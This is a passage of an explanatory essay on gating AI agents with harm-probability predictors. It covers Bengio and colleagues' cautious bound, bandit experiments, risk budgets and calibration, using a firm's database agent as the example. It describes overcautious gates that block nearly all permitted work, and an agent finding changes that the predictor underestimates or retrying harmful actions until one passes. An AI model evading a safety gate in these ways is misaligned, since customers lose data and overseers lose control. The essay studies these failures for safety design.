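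With such a small cutoff, theories take a long time to drop out. Suppose the firm runs more merges from the acquired shop with human approval, none causes harm, and the outcomes are independent under each of the three theories. With κ at 0.05, the cautious bound falls to 0.001 after 28 merges. With κ at 5 × 10⁻⁸, the theory about the deleting script drops out after 15 merges, but the theory about shared names remains plausible until about 750 have run. Until then the bound is at least 0.02, so a gate with C at 0.01 blocks each of these merges.

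Bengio and colleagues adapted the result about the plausible set from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which has the same drawback. In that paper, an AI system imitates a person and asks that person what to do when it is uncertain. In one illustration with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, many models of the person were still in the set after 1,000 steps. The paper gives an upper limit on how much the system will ask, but with a suitable cutoff the limit grows with roughly the fourth power of the inverse of the correct model's prior weight, so halving that weight makes the limit about sixteen times higher.

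The choice of δ also matters because δ is the probability that the true theory drops out of the plausible set at some point, after which the gate may repeatedly underestimate harm. If the firm sets C at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that an allowed change causes harm with probability below about 0.051, the sum of the two. To make δ as small as C, the firm would have to lower κ by another factor of 50, to 10⁻⁹ for a theory with an initial probability of one in a million.

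Overcaution can also persist because a blocked merge produces no data. Some simple theories that fit any amount of data may predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues list limiting the influence of such theories as an open problem. They suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The firm's reviewer is such a mentor and can run some of the blocked merges under supervision. The firm would lose that source of evidence if it dropped the approval step altogether.

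### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules in their simulated game, the exploding bandit, in which each of the agent's ten actions is an arm of an imaginary slot machine. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

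Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and all start with the same weight. After every reward, the computer updates the exact posterior of each list. The agent picks arms at random but favours those with a high expected reward.

If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Bengio and colleagues made the most profitable arms the most dangerous to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. They set the limit at about the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so pulling an arm that good causes an explosion half the time. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

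The experiments compared four gates at several values of C. One gate used the true hidden list, which gave it the real harm probability of every arm. The other three used the averaged estimate, the product rule and the cautious bound, respectively, and the cautious bound was tested with a range of cutoffs.

The cheating gate almost eliminated explosions when C was small enough. At C = 0.1, explosions were common even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each would make an explosion about 93 percent likely. The averaged estimate also prevented explosions at small values of C. At larger values it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating gate.

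The results for the cautious bound depended heavily on κ. When κ was near 1, the bound took into account hardly any theories besides the most probable one, so the gate rarely rejected an action and the agent often exploded. The extra risk raised the agent's reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high κ the reward began to fall because too many games ended early. When κ was near 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. Raising C didn't help much, because the bound was usually far above the true harm probability. The product rule was similarly strict, although the game violates its assumption of independent data.

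At middle cutoffs, the cautious bound performed much like the averaged estimate, sometimes producing more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the bound over the average.

However, the game suits averaging unusually well. Averaging depends on calibrated posteriors, and the posteriors here were calibrated because the computer drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the gates used as their prior. The cautious bound should outperform averaging when the prior is wrong, but none of the games tested that.

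Bengio and colleagues separately measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. For this measurement, the agent picked arms uniformly at random without a gate, and explosions didn't end the game. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the bound holds in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024κ of cases. This fraction is about 90 percent at κ = 0.0001, and there is no guarantee once κ is above about 0.001. At the larger values of κ, the bound held much more often than guaranteed.

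However, most of those successes came from arms that weren't very dangerous. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a gate with a large κ usually underestimated the harm. This is probably because very dangerous arms are rare, so a theory that is wrong about one of them tends to give it a lower, more typical probability of harm.

A firm that checked its own gate could make the same mistake. Suppose 9,990 of its 10,000 yearly changes are nearly harmless and get estimates slightly above the true probability of harm, while the other ten are dangerous and get estimates far below it. The bound would hold for 99.9 percent of changes but fail for all ten dangerous ones. The firm should measure underestimates separately for changes that turn out to be dangerous, though with only ten a year, a reliable figure would take a long time to get.

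### Is the true theory among those considered?

All the guarantees require the true theory to have a positive prior. The bandit game meets this condition by design. Bengio and colleagues use an example equivalent to a coin toss to show what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose the coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70 percent of the time or 30 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3.

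After 1,000 tosses, a fair coin typically has a surplus of about 32 heads or 32 tails, which is enough for the predictor to favour one theory by hundreds of billions to one. As the tosses continue, the surplus changes sign again and again, and the predictor becomes almost certain of each false theory in turn. More data never leads it to settle on an estimate of 50 percent for heads, because neither of its theories gives that probability. Lowering κ doesn't help either, since both theories are wrong.

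If the data are independent but the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict the data overall. But a theory can be close overall and wrong about harm. If 9,900 of the firm's 10,000 yearly changes are address corrections, a theory that predicts addresses slightly better can end up with a higher posterior probability than one that is right about merges.

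Bengio proposes considering an enormous range of theories. In 2024, he wanted the range to include a correct hypothesis, "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive" by combining pieces of existing theories that fit the data. The weaker requirement is much easier to meet, but the theorems don't cover it, because the best available theory may still understate the harm.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the stronger requirement that at least one correct theory be in the range. They defend it by letting theories be computer programs of any length, combined with natural language and mathematics. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules, so they argue that programs can express every known scientific model. This makes it plausible that a correct theory is in the range, but that theory gets little weight because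 they also want the prior to shrink exponentially with program length.

Programs and sentences also meet the condition that the theories be countable, because all finite strings of characters can be listed in order. Ordinary statistical models often don't meet it. If the merging routine's failure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior would give each exact value a weight of zero. The limit, δ times that weight, would also be zero, so no positive cutoff would satisfy the theorem. The firm could consider only rates with six decimal places, but the true rate might then fall between two of them. Other theorems show that for smooth models with a few unknown numbers, the posterior gathers around the true values. Bengio and colleagues cite these results but don't derive a harm bound from them.

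Requiring a single theory of everything relevant may be a mistake. When people consider a risky decision, they usually think of a few ways it could go wrong without first modeling the whole world. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that work with such partial explanations, which would also remove the need for a prior that includes one complete and correct model. They list this as an open problem in the oracle paper.

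### Computing the posterior

So far, we have assumed that the predictor has the exact posterior. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the oracle paper, expected readers to object that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part, and he agreed. He thought it would take several advances, possibly including a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of making a model report what it knows instead of what people would believe. He described the goal as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

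The proofs show that a gate with the exact posterior and a small enough cutoff would be unlikely to understate harm, but they don't show how to build one for a real database. The bandit game needed 1,024 theories, and each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles that number. With 300 unknowns, there would be more theories than atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could score them one by one.

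Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior probability directly from a question. This is called amortized inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later answer takes little computation. They cite work that has used the method to infer causal structures and to sample from difficult distributions in language models.

Bengio argues that this makes safety improve with computing power. A fixed set of data has one correct posterior, and the network can approximate it more closely with more computing power. In most accounts of catastrophic risk, by contrast, more powerful AI increases the risk. The argument supports giving the predictor more computing power, but even a perfect approximation of the posterior is wrong about the merge if the prior left out the deleting script or the data contain no trace of it.

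The cautious bound is harder to approximate than the average because the gate has to find the most alarming theory in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. With random sampling, a theory with a posterior of 5 × 10⁻⁸ appears about once in 20 million samples, and the gate would need to find it before every change. The researchers suggest using sampling methods from optimization to focus the search on the most promising theories, but they haven't tested such a search in a gate.

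In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a way to reach an average without listing complete theories. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. For the merge from the acquired shop, it might propose "the merge triggers a script that deletes order histories". The predictor estimates the probability that the statement is true, then the probability of harm in either case. If these are 0.02, 0.60 if true and 0.0026 if false, the result is

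0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.0145,

the same as the average over the three theories. The firm also gets a reason that a person can check, in this case by looking for the script. A cautious gate could use the 0.60 instead of the average, much like a person imagining how the merge might go wrong, although nobody has proved a bound for that version. Either way, the answer depends on the Explainer proposing the right statement. If it draws a few statements at random and the script has only a 2 percent chance of existing, it may well leave the script out.

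The 2026 paper also claims that, with enough computing power, the chance shrinks towards zero of meeting a question on which the predictor is very confident but the exact posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues do not say how fast it shrinks, and they recommend wider margins and more frequent abstention in the meantime. The claim covers only how often such questions come up, so the predictor could still be confidently wrong about a rare one. The merge from the acquired shop is rare, and a trained network is most likely to go wrong on inputs unlike those it has seen.

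## Choosing the threshold

Even a threshold C as low as 0.001 could allow about ten harm events a year if each of the firm's 10,000 yearly changes had a harm probability just below it. The firm can set a better threshold based on the cost of a harm event or the total risk it is willing to accept.

### Weighing the benefit against the loss

Suppose a change is worth b to the firm and a harm event would cost it L. A change with harm probability p then costs p × L on average, so the firm should allow it if

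b > p × L, which means p < b/L.

The threshold C is therefore b/L. If a corrected address saves the firm $1 in returned mail, and a harm event costs $1,000,000 in legal fees and lost customers, C is one in a million. C is one in 2,000 for a merge that saves $500. A single threshold for both would be too strict for merges or too loose for addresses.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a block. The $500 figure applies only if a blocked merge never runs. Suppose the firm instead sends blocked merges to a reviewer, who costs $40 per merge and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones. Harmless merges now run whether or not they are blocked, so the threshold only determines which merges get reviewed. Skipping a review saves $40 but adds 0.8 × p × $1,000,000 to the average loss, so it is worthwhile only if p is below one in 20,000. This threshold is ten times stricter than before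 because blocking a merge is now cheaper.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and says it struggles with harms to the public and harms that are hard to quantify. The problem of harm to the public applies to the firm, because customers suffer part of the damage from a leak. If the firm counts only its own losses, L is too low and C too high.

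Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000,000 costs $1 on average, but a firm that the loss would bankrupt has good reason to pay more than $1 to avoid the risk.

### Dividing up a yearly risk budget

The firm could start instead from a risk budget, the total harm probability it will accept over a whole deployment. Suppose it accepts a 1 percent chance of at least one harm event in a year. If n changes each have a harm probability of p and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm event is

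1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This formula gives the earlier figures of 93 percent for 25 bandit actions at 10 percent each and 63 percent for 10,000 changes at one in 10,000 each. To keep the chance of at least one harm at 1 percent over 10,000 equally risky changes, the firm can accept a harm probability of about one in a million for each change.

Dividing 1 percent by 10,000 gives almost the same answer, and it works even if the risks are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never higher than the sum of their probabilities. However, limiting the chance of at least one harm event doesn't limit how many happen. If most of the risk comes from a single bug in the merging routine, a year with any harm events is likely to have many.

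If the gate uses the cautious bound, the budget also has to cover δ, the probability that the bound fails. A δ of 0.05 is five times the whole budget. A δ of 0.005 would leave the firm half the budget for the changes themselves, or one in two million for each.

### Equal shares or a running total

Equal shares waste much of the budget when some changes are riskier than others. Suppose the year's work is 9,900 address corrections, each with a one in 100 million chance of causing harm, and 100 merges, each with a one in 20,000 chance. Together they have about a 0.5 percent chance of causing harm, which is well within the budget, but a ceiling of one in a million per change would block every merge.

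A running total avoids this. The gate adds up the harm estimates of the changes it has allowed and blocks any change that would take the sum above 1 percent. All 100 merges would pass. This cap limits the yearly risk even if later changes depend on the results of earlier ones, as long as each estimate is correct given everything that happened before it.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents doing multi-step tasks. The system compares each step's estimated tail risk (the risk of an unusually bad outcome) with the remaining risk budget. If the step fits within the budget, it goes ahead, and the workflow stops afterwards if the step uses up the budget exactly. If the step would exceed the budget, the system returns to its previous state and tries a different action.

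Retrying can make a harmful action more likely to get past the gate. If the gate passes 5 percent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 20 different harmful actions has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

A running total can also reach its limit early. One unusual merge in January with a harm probability of 0.8 percent would pass without review, leaving room for only about 40 of the 100 ordinary merges. The firm could prevent this by also setting a limit for each merge, for example 0.01 percent, which would send the unusual merge to the reviewer.

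*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared limits on single actions with a running total in a simulation that counted money instead of harm probability. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time.

Every purchase passed the limits on single orders, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. These limits had been safe with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, losses reached 48 times the tolerance. The running total included 52 percent of each order's value before the purchase went through, because in 95 percent of cases the company would lose no more than that. With this running total, losses averaged about half the tolerance for every number of agents.

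Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stopped all purchases once the company had observed $250,000 in losses. When the company learned of losses late, total losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. For the same reason, the firm has to deduct each change's estimated risk before the change runs. If it waits until harm occurs, the damage may already be irreversible.

The running total works only if the charges are correct. When Mohammadi set them at half their correct level, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs. In another test, the event that triggered the purchases also cut the share of each purchase that the company could recover from 75 to 25 percent. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, even though the running total stayed within the budget.

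A harm predictor could fail in the same way. If it is wrong about the merging routine, it will probably understate the risk of many merges at once, and those errors will add up unseen in the running total.

### What a limit on log-odds does

When harm could happen whether or not a change runs, the cost calculation should use only the probability of harm that the change adds. The limit α in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues applies instead to the increase in log-odds. When the probabilities of harm with and without the change are small, that increase depends on their ratio. The two measures can rank changes very differently, as the following table shows for α = 1 and a harm that costs $1,000,000.

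| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Excess log-odds | Gate with α = 1 | Added average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.30 | blocks | $9 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | releases | $100,000 |

The gate prevents a change with an average loss of $9 and permits one with an average loss of $100,000. A more serious harm event would raise both losses by the same factor, so the permitted change would still cost about 11,000 times as much as the prevented one.

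Replacing very small probabilities with a fixed value ε changes the result again. Bengio and colleagues don't say how small ε should be. If a designer chose 0.0001, both probabilities in the first row would become 0.0001, the excess would be zero, and the gate would release the change. With α = 1, any change that raises the risk from almost nothing to less than about 0.00027 would pass. If all 10,000 yearly changes carried a risk just below that level, the firm would have a 93 percent chance of at least one harm event that year. A designer who wants to enforce a limit of one in a million has to set ε below one in a million.

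A log-odds limit suits harm events with a low and steady background risk, because it then amounts to a limit on added probability. If the background risk p₀ is small, a limit of C on the added probability corresponds to

α ≈ ln(1 + C/p₀).

When C and p₀ are both one in a million, α is 0.69. But when H covers the whole database, the firm's background risk is 0.008, and α would have to be about 0.00013. The predictor would then have to distinguish a risk of 0.008000 from one of 0.008001, which probably no trained network can do.

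Log-odds also have an advantage when the predictor's errors are consistent. If the predictor overstates every small risk tenfold, the ratio between two estimates stays the same, but a limit on added probability becomes ten times stricter in effect. A limit on added probability works better when the background risk is high or the firm has a yearly risk budget. An absolute limit can serve as a backstop to either.

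### One release or a whole deployment

The limit α applies to the release of one output. For the whole deployment, Bengio and colleagues define a second limit, A_safe, on how much using the gated predictor can raise the probability of H above what it would be if every answer were "no prediction". This increase is also measured in log-odds. The baseline for A_safe is fixed, so it never includes the risk from earlier releases, as the baseline for α can.

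Even when each release stays below α, the risks can compound, as with the ten changes that each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.5. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues say that keeping every release below α does not guarantee that the deployment stays below A_safe, even if the predictor outputs the exact posterior. They treat the deployment limit as a separate condition that designers have to check or assume.

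To connect the two limits, designers would have to show how the increases from individual releases combine. If the number of releases is bounded, they could then divide A_safe among them, either in fixed shares or by keeping a running total. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, including whether the total should reset after each task.

In the simplest case, the increases add up. If the firm accepted a doubling of the odds over the year, A_safe would be 0.69, and each of 10,000 changes could have an excess of at most 0.000069. But the increases may not add up if the gate evaluates several changes at once. For example, deleting either a customer's record or its backup is fairly safe while the other exists. If the gate assesses each deletion assuming the other won't happen, it approves both and the customer's data is lost.

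Designers can't strengthen the 2026 safety argument just by choosing a very small A_safe. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose deployment would exceed A_safe. A lower A_safe reduces the risk that remains when the predictor is not dangerous, but it usually makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the bound. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate the two quantities in the bound.

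Engineers also combine guarantees using probabilistic contracts. A contract states that if a component's input meets certain assumptions, its output will have a given property with at least a given probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three contracts for an AI agent's plan, one for each layer. In their example, a care robot visits residents in their rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home, the second checks that current conditions allow it, and the third prevents collisions while the robot moves.

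If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, whether or not their failures are related. The exact probability is the product of three probabilities: that the first layer works, that the second works if the first does, and that the third works if both do.

These formulas combine different checks on one plan. The same arithmetic could cover 10,000 successive changes, which would turn the first formula into the equal-shares budget. But that calculation requires the harm probability of each change, and α limits only an increase relative to withholding. So the contracts don't provide the missing link between α and A_safe.

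The formulas also require probabilities that nobody can yet estimate reliably for agents built on language models. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of such an agent depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods don't apply. If several layers rely on the same language model, one fault can make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues see their formulas as a target for certification and don't claim that a firm could use them to certify an agent today.

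### When the gate blocks too much

A very low threshold may block almost everything. Suppose the true harm probability of an address correction is one in 100 million, but the predictor never gives an estimate below one in 100,000 because it can't rule out an unknown fault. With C at one in a million, the gate blocks all 9,900 corrections. If reviewing each one costs 50 cents, the firm spends $4,950 a year to prevent an average loss of about $80. Bensalem and colleagues note that a sufficiently conservative layer could be certified as safe while blocking every action. The strictest gates in the bandit game blocked nearly every action.

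False alarms can also make the reviewer less careful. If ten of the year's changes are harmful and the gate blocks all of them along with 5 percent of the harmless ones, the reviewer sees about 50 harmless changes for every harmful one. After months of this, the reviewer may approve changes without reading them, and the gate would then offer little protection.

The firm will probably feel more pressure to loosen the gate than to tighten it, because employees notice every correction the gate delays but may never learn that a blocked merge would have destroyed data. Mohammadi found a similar asymmetry. When charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5 percent of the purchases by value, which any manager would notice, but when charges were too low, there was no visible problem until the losses occurred.

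If the firm decides to loosen the gate, raising C is better than switching to a predictor because it blocks less, since that would select for low harm estimates. C is set in the code around the predictor, so changing it doesn't bias the predictor's estimates. The firm should also decide in advance who may raise C and on what grounds, so that a week of complaints isn't enough reason to raise it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a human mentor as a remedy for overcaution. The mentor helps mainly against theories that predict a lot of harm. About 750 harmless merges under supervision were enough to rule out a theory that put the risk at 2 percent. But a theory that puts the risk at one in 100,000 predicts that 750 merges will almost certainly go well, so the mentor's evidence barely counts against it. A gate with C at one in a million therefore keeps blocking merges.

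The gate could also have an outcome between allowing and blocking. *DreamGuard* (2026) passes, holds or blocks each action. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps, and the hold triggers a cautious intervention. The firm could let changes with estimates below one in a million run, block those above 1 percent and send the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer would not have to check the changes with the highest estimates, but would still have to check the address corrections, because their estimates fall in the middle range.

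A third remedy is to allow a limited number of exceptions. In Mohammadi's simulation, the burst of purchases used up the budget, and the gate then blocked ordinary purchases for the rest of the day. When an authority could approve up to 50 further purchases, 93 percent of later purchases went through, which added $75,000 in potential losses. The simulation counted this amount separately as approved risk, so the exceptions did not enlarge the budget.

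### Who sets the limit

Some industries have had numerical limits for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A common principle for risks in between is to reduce them as far as reasonably practicable.

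Companies that develop the most capable AI systems mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, for example at helping with cyberattacks, that trigger certain safeguards. Reaching one shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, so the firm can't turn these thresholds into a value for C. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 10 percent on how far it expressed its risk tolerance in numbers. The provider defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

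AI developers also often measure a new system's risk against a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every developer does this, the baseline can rise with each release while the total risk grows unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. A gate that relies only on α has the same weakness. A_safe avoids it for a single system, but if a thousand firms deploy agents, each can still treat the risk from the other 999 as background.

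The Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic aircraft accidents may happen, and manufacturers have to comply. Most AI developers choose their own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues likewise leave A_safe to the designer. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public in the choice, for example through panels that represent different groups. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, treats the limit as a setting to calibrate for each deployment and says the language model should not supply it.

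The firm saves money by dropping human approval, while its customers bear much of the risk. This is a good reason for someone outside the firm, such as a data protection regulator, to set the yearly risk budget. The firm could then decide how to divide the budget among its changes, since it knows best which ones are worth the risk.

### Can anyone measure one in a million?

One objection to all of these limits is that a probability of one in a million may be too small to verify. If a type of change has caused no harm in n independent trials, the firm can be 95 percent confident only that its probability of harm is below about 3/n. To confirm a limit of one in a million, the firm would need about three million harmless changes, which would take it 300 years.

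*agent-risk* (2026) derives a minimum for the average number of live runs that any certification procedure needs. Suppose an agent's true harm probability is half the limit, and the firm accepts a 5 percent chance of certifying an unsafe agent or rejecting this safe one. If the limit is one in a million, the minimum is about 17 million runs.

Direct measurement is even harder for disasters that have never happened. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions or are very uncertain. It also recommends considering small harms that can compound, which a threshold for single catastrophes would miss.

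A safety margin doesn't help if the predictor's likely error is larger than C. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin for uncertainty, which developers often leave out. A gate could include one by requiring an estimate below C minus the predictor's largest likely error. But if the estimate could be wrong by 0.001 and C is one in a million, the estimate would have to be negative to pass, so the gate would block everything.

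Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident by breaking it into a chain of more common failures and estimating the probability of each. The firm could do the same. If one merge in 1,000 deletes a record and one backup in 1,000 fails, several thousand trials of each would be enough for rough estimates. The probability of losing a record for good would then be about one in a million per merge. However, this calculation assumes the two failures are independent, and a script that deletes a record from both the database and the backup would make the true probability much higher.

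## Checking the predictor on actions unlike its data

Since the firm can't measure a risk of one in a million directly, it has to rely on the predictor's estimate. It can compare the estimates with the outcomes in its log, but the log contains mostly address corrections and ordinary merges. If the firm drops the approval step, the agent may also make changes unlike those the predictor learned from, such as the first merge of customer tables from two countries.

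### Why good average calibration isn't enough

If the predictor gives each of 1,000 changes a 0.1 percent chance of harm and is right, the firm has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no harm. If the true rate is 0.3 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. A run without harm is therefore only about seven times as likely at the lower rate. With 50 changes of a new type, the chances of such a run are 95 and 86 percent, so the firm learns almost nothing from it.

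Overall accuracy scores hide this kind of error too. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is p, a forecaster who gives q scores worse than one who gives p by (q − p)² on average. Giving 0.001 instead of 0.003 adds 0.000004 to the expected score. Giving 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds 0.01, which is 2,500 times as much, although a gate would block the change either way. With the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the ratio is about 16. On either score, a predictor can improve overall while getting worse on the questions that affect the gate's decisions.

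Average calibration also depends on the mix of changes. Suppose the predictor gives each of the year's 10,000 changes a risk of 0.001, but the true risk is 0.0009 for 9,900 routine changes and 0.011 for 100 novel ones. The firm should expect about ten harm events, which matches the predictor's estimate. After the expansion, the agent makes 7,000 routine changes and 3,000 novel ones. The predictor's estimate is still ten harm events, but the true expected number is now about 39, even though the predictor's error on each type of change is the same as before.

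### How close the predictor gets to the posterior

Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that the predictor converges to the exact posterior probability over the questions that come up in deployment (Assumption 4.13). Under this assumption, as training continues, the share of questions on which the predictor is off by more than a margin δ approaches zero, and so does δ.

From this they derive a property called epistemic caution. For a chosen ρ, a predictor fails on a question if its answer is below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.002, it fails if it puts the risk from a merge below 0.001 when the posterior puts it above 0.002. According to Proposition 4.14, such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training.

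The proof is short because every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2, and gaps of that size become rare by assumption. The proposition is therefore only as strong as that assumption. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by requiring a training objective whose only optimum is the posterior, but real training may stop far from that optimum.

The assumption also limits the absolute error, whereas the gate needs a small relative error. If δ is 0.0005, a predictor can output almost zero for a change whose posterior risk is 0.0005 and still be within the margin. The log-odds version of the gate has the same problem. If a deletion raises the posterior risk from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the excess log-odds are 1.61, and a gate with α = 1 should block it. A predictor that outputs 0.0002 and 0.0004 is off by only 0.0001 each time, but the excess falls to 0.69 and the gate allows the deletion.

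Claim 4.18 suggests a safety margin of δ. With C at 0.001 and δ at 0.0002, the gate would allow only changes with estimates below 0.0008. The claim still allows a small probability β that the predictor's error is greater than δ. With β at 0.001, that could happen for about ten of the firm's 10,000 changes, and the claim doesn't rule out that those are the ten harmful ones.

The firm would also need a value for δ, which is hard to find because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real database. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work. They suggest building a separate estimator of the error, so that the gate could be stricter where the predictor is less reliable.

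They also admit, in Remark 4.15, that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that failed when new experiments tested them under unfamiliar conditions. "Rare" here means that a question seldom comes up in deployment, and expanding the agent's autonomy changes which questions are rare. Merges across two countries may account for one question in 10,000 while a person approves every change, and one in ten a year later.

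The agent also influences which actions the predictor has to assess. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a system optimizing against an overconfident model of the world can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Similarly, an agent that looks for profitable changes with low harm estimates will tend to find changes whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if nobody designed it to deceive the gate.

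### Two ways to miss a hazard

In the earlier example, the merge from the acquired shop might trigger an old script that deletes order histories. Averaging over three theories gave a risk of 0.0145. If the trained network outputs 0.0008 for this merge, its estimate doesn't match the posterior, because it doesn't reflect the evidence for the script in the data.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explained how this can happen by comparing training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. Each point on the map is a theory, its height is the theory's probability, and the network learns the height only at points it has visited. It may never reach the mountain that represents the deleting script. As a partial remedy, they suggest supplying all existing human theories as starting points. The firm could supply old incident reports and the software vendor's list of known bugs.

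More computation can reduce this error without new data. The developers can generate artificial examples from their existing theories, including dangerous situations that are rare in the log, and train the network on them. Developers of self-driving cars already use simulated traffic this way. The predictor can also consult the Explainer for longer on a difficult question.

In the second kind of error, the posterior itself is too low. Suppose the shop's previous owner installed the script without documenting it, and no merge has ever triggered it. The exact posterior might then be 0.0008, and a network that reproduced it perfectly would let the merge through.

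Missing evidence doesn't always produce a low estimate. If the data include a hundred other company takeovers, and undocumented scripts caused damage in two of them, a good posterior should give this merge a risk of around 2 percent. To produce that estimate, the predictor needs to group the merge with those takeovers rather than with the firm's 500 routine merges.

Past-future mechanism sharing, a requirement in the 2026 paper, is meant to make such transfer possible. Every future event must share its causal mechanism with some past event, just as the same laws of physics apply everywhere. This rules out a future that works by entirely new rules, but the predictor may still fail to identify which of the old rules applies.

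The predictor may also have learned a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a predictor with limited computing power will tend to use approximate theories that need little computation, much as chemists rarely calculate from quantum physics. Such theories hold only in a limited domain. "A merge can be reversed from the backup" may be an excellent approximation for the firm's own tables but false for the shop's tables, which have a separate backup system.

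If a longer calculation changes the predictor's answer a lot, the first answer was probably a poor approximation of the posterior. But the posterior itself may be wrong even if the answer stays the same. The firm can check that only by collecting evidence, for instance by running the merge on a copy of both databases, including the scripts.

### Premises that almost never occur

As the example of the empty customer table showed, a harm probability is undefined if its premise is impossible. It also becomes unreliable if the premise is merely very improbable. The conditional probability is

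P(H | premise) = P(H and premise) / P(premise).

If the premise has a probability of one in a million, and harm and the premise together have a probability of 20 in a billion, then the risk of harm given the premise is the second number divided by the first, or 0.02. An error of 20 in a billion in the joint probability can reduce that risk to zero or double it to 0.04. For a premise with a probability of 0.1, the same error would change the risk by only 0.0000002. If developers train the predictor by checking whether its probabilities multiply correctly, a badly wrong answer about a near-impossible premise will add almost nothing to the training loss.

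This is why the 2025 proposal has the gate refuse such questions: refusing is safer than using a number that training has hardly constrained. But setting a cutoff is difficult because a detailed description is always improbable. A context that lists 200,000 customer records has a tiny probability even on an ordinary day. The gate has to check the probability of the unusual feature itself, such as the agent merging tables from two countries.

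This problem directly affects decisions to expand an agent's autonomy. In the Bayesian oracle paper, a theory describes both how the agent behaved while the data were collected and how the database responds. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that a theory gives outcome probabilities only for combinations of state and action to which it assigns nonzero probability. If a theory assigns zero probability to the agent merging tables across countries, because no reviewer ever allowed it, conditioning on such a merge means dividing by zero.

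The 2026 gate avoids this problem by having the predictor estimate what would happen if someone made the merge run. The estimate no longer has to account for why the agent would propose the merge. But the predictor still has to estimate what the merge would do, and it has no examples to draw on. A firm that refused every premise absent from its log would avoid these errors, but it would also block most of the new work it wanted the expansion for.

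### Tests before the expansion

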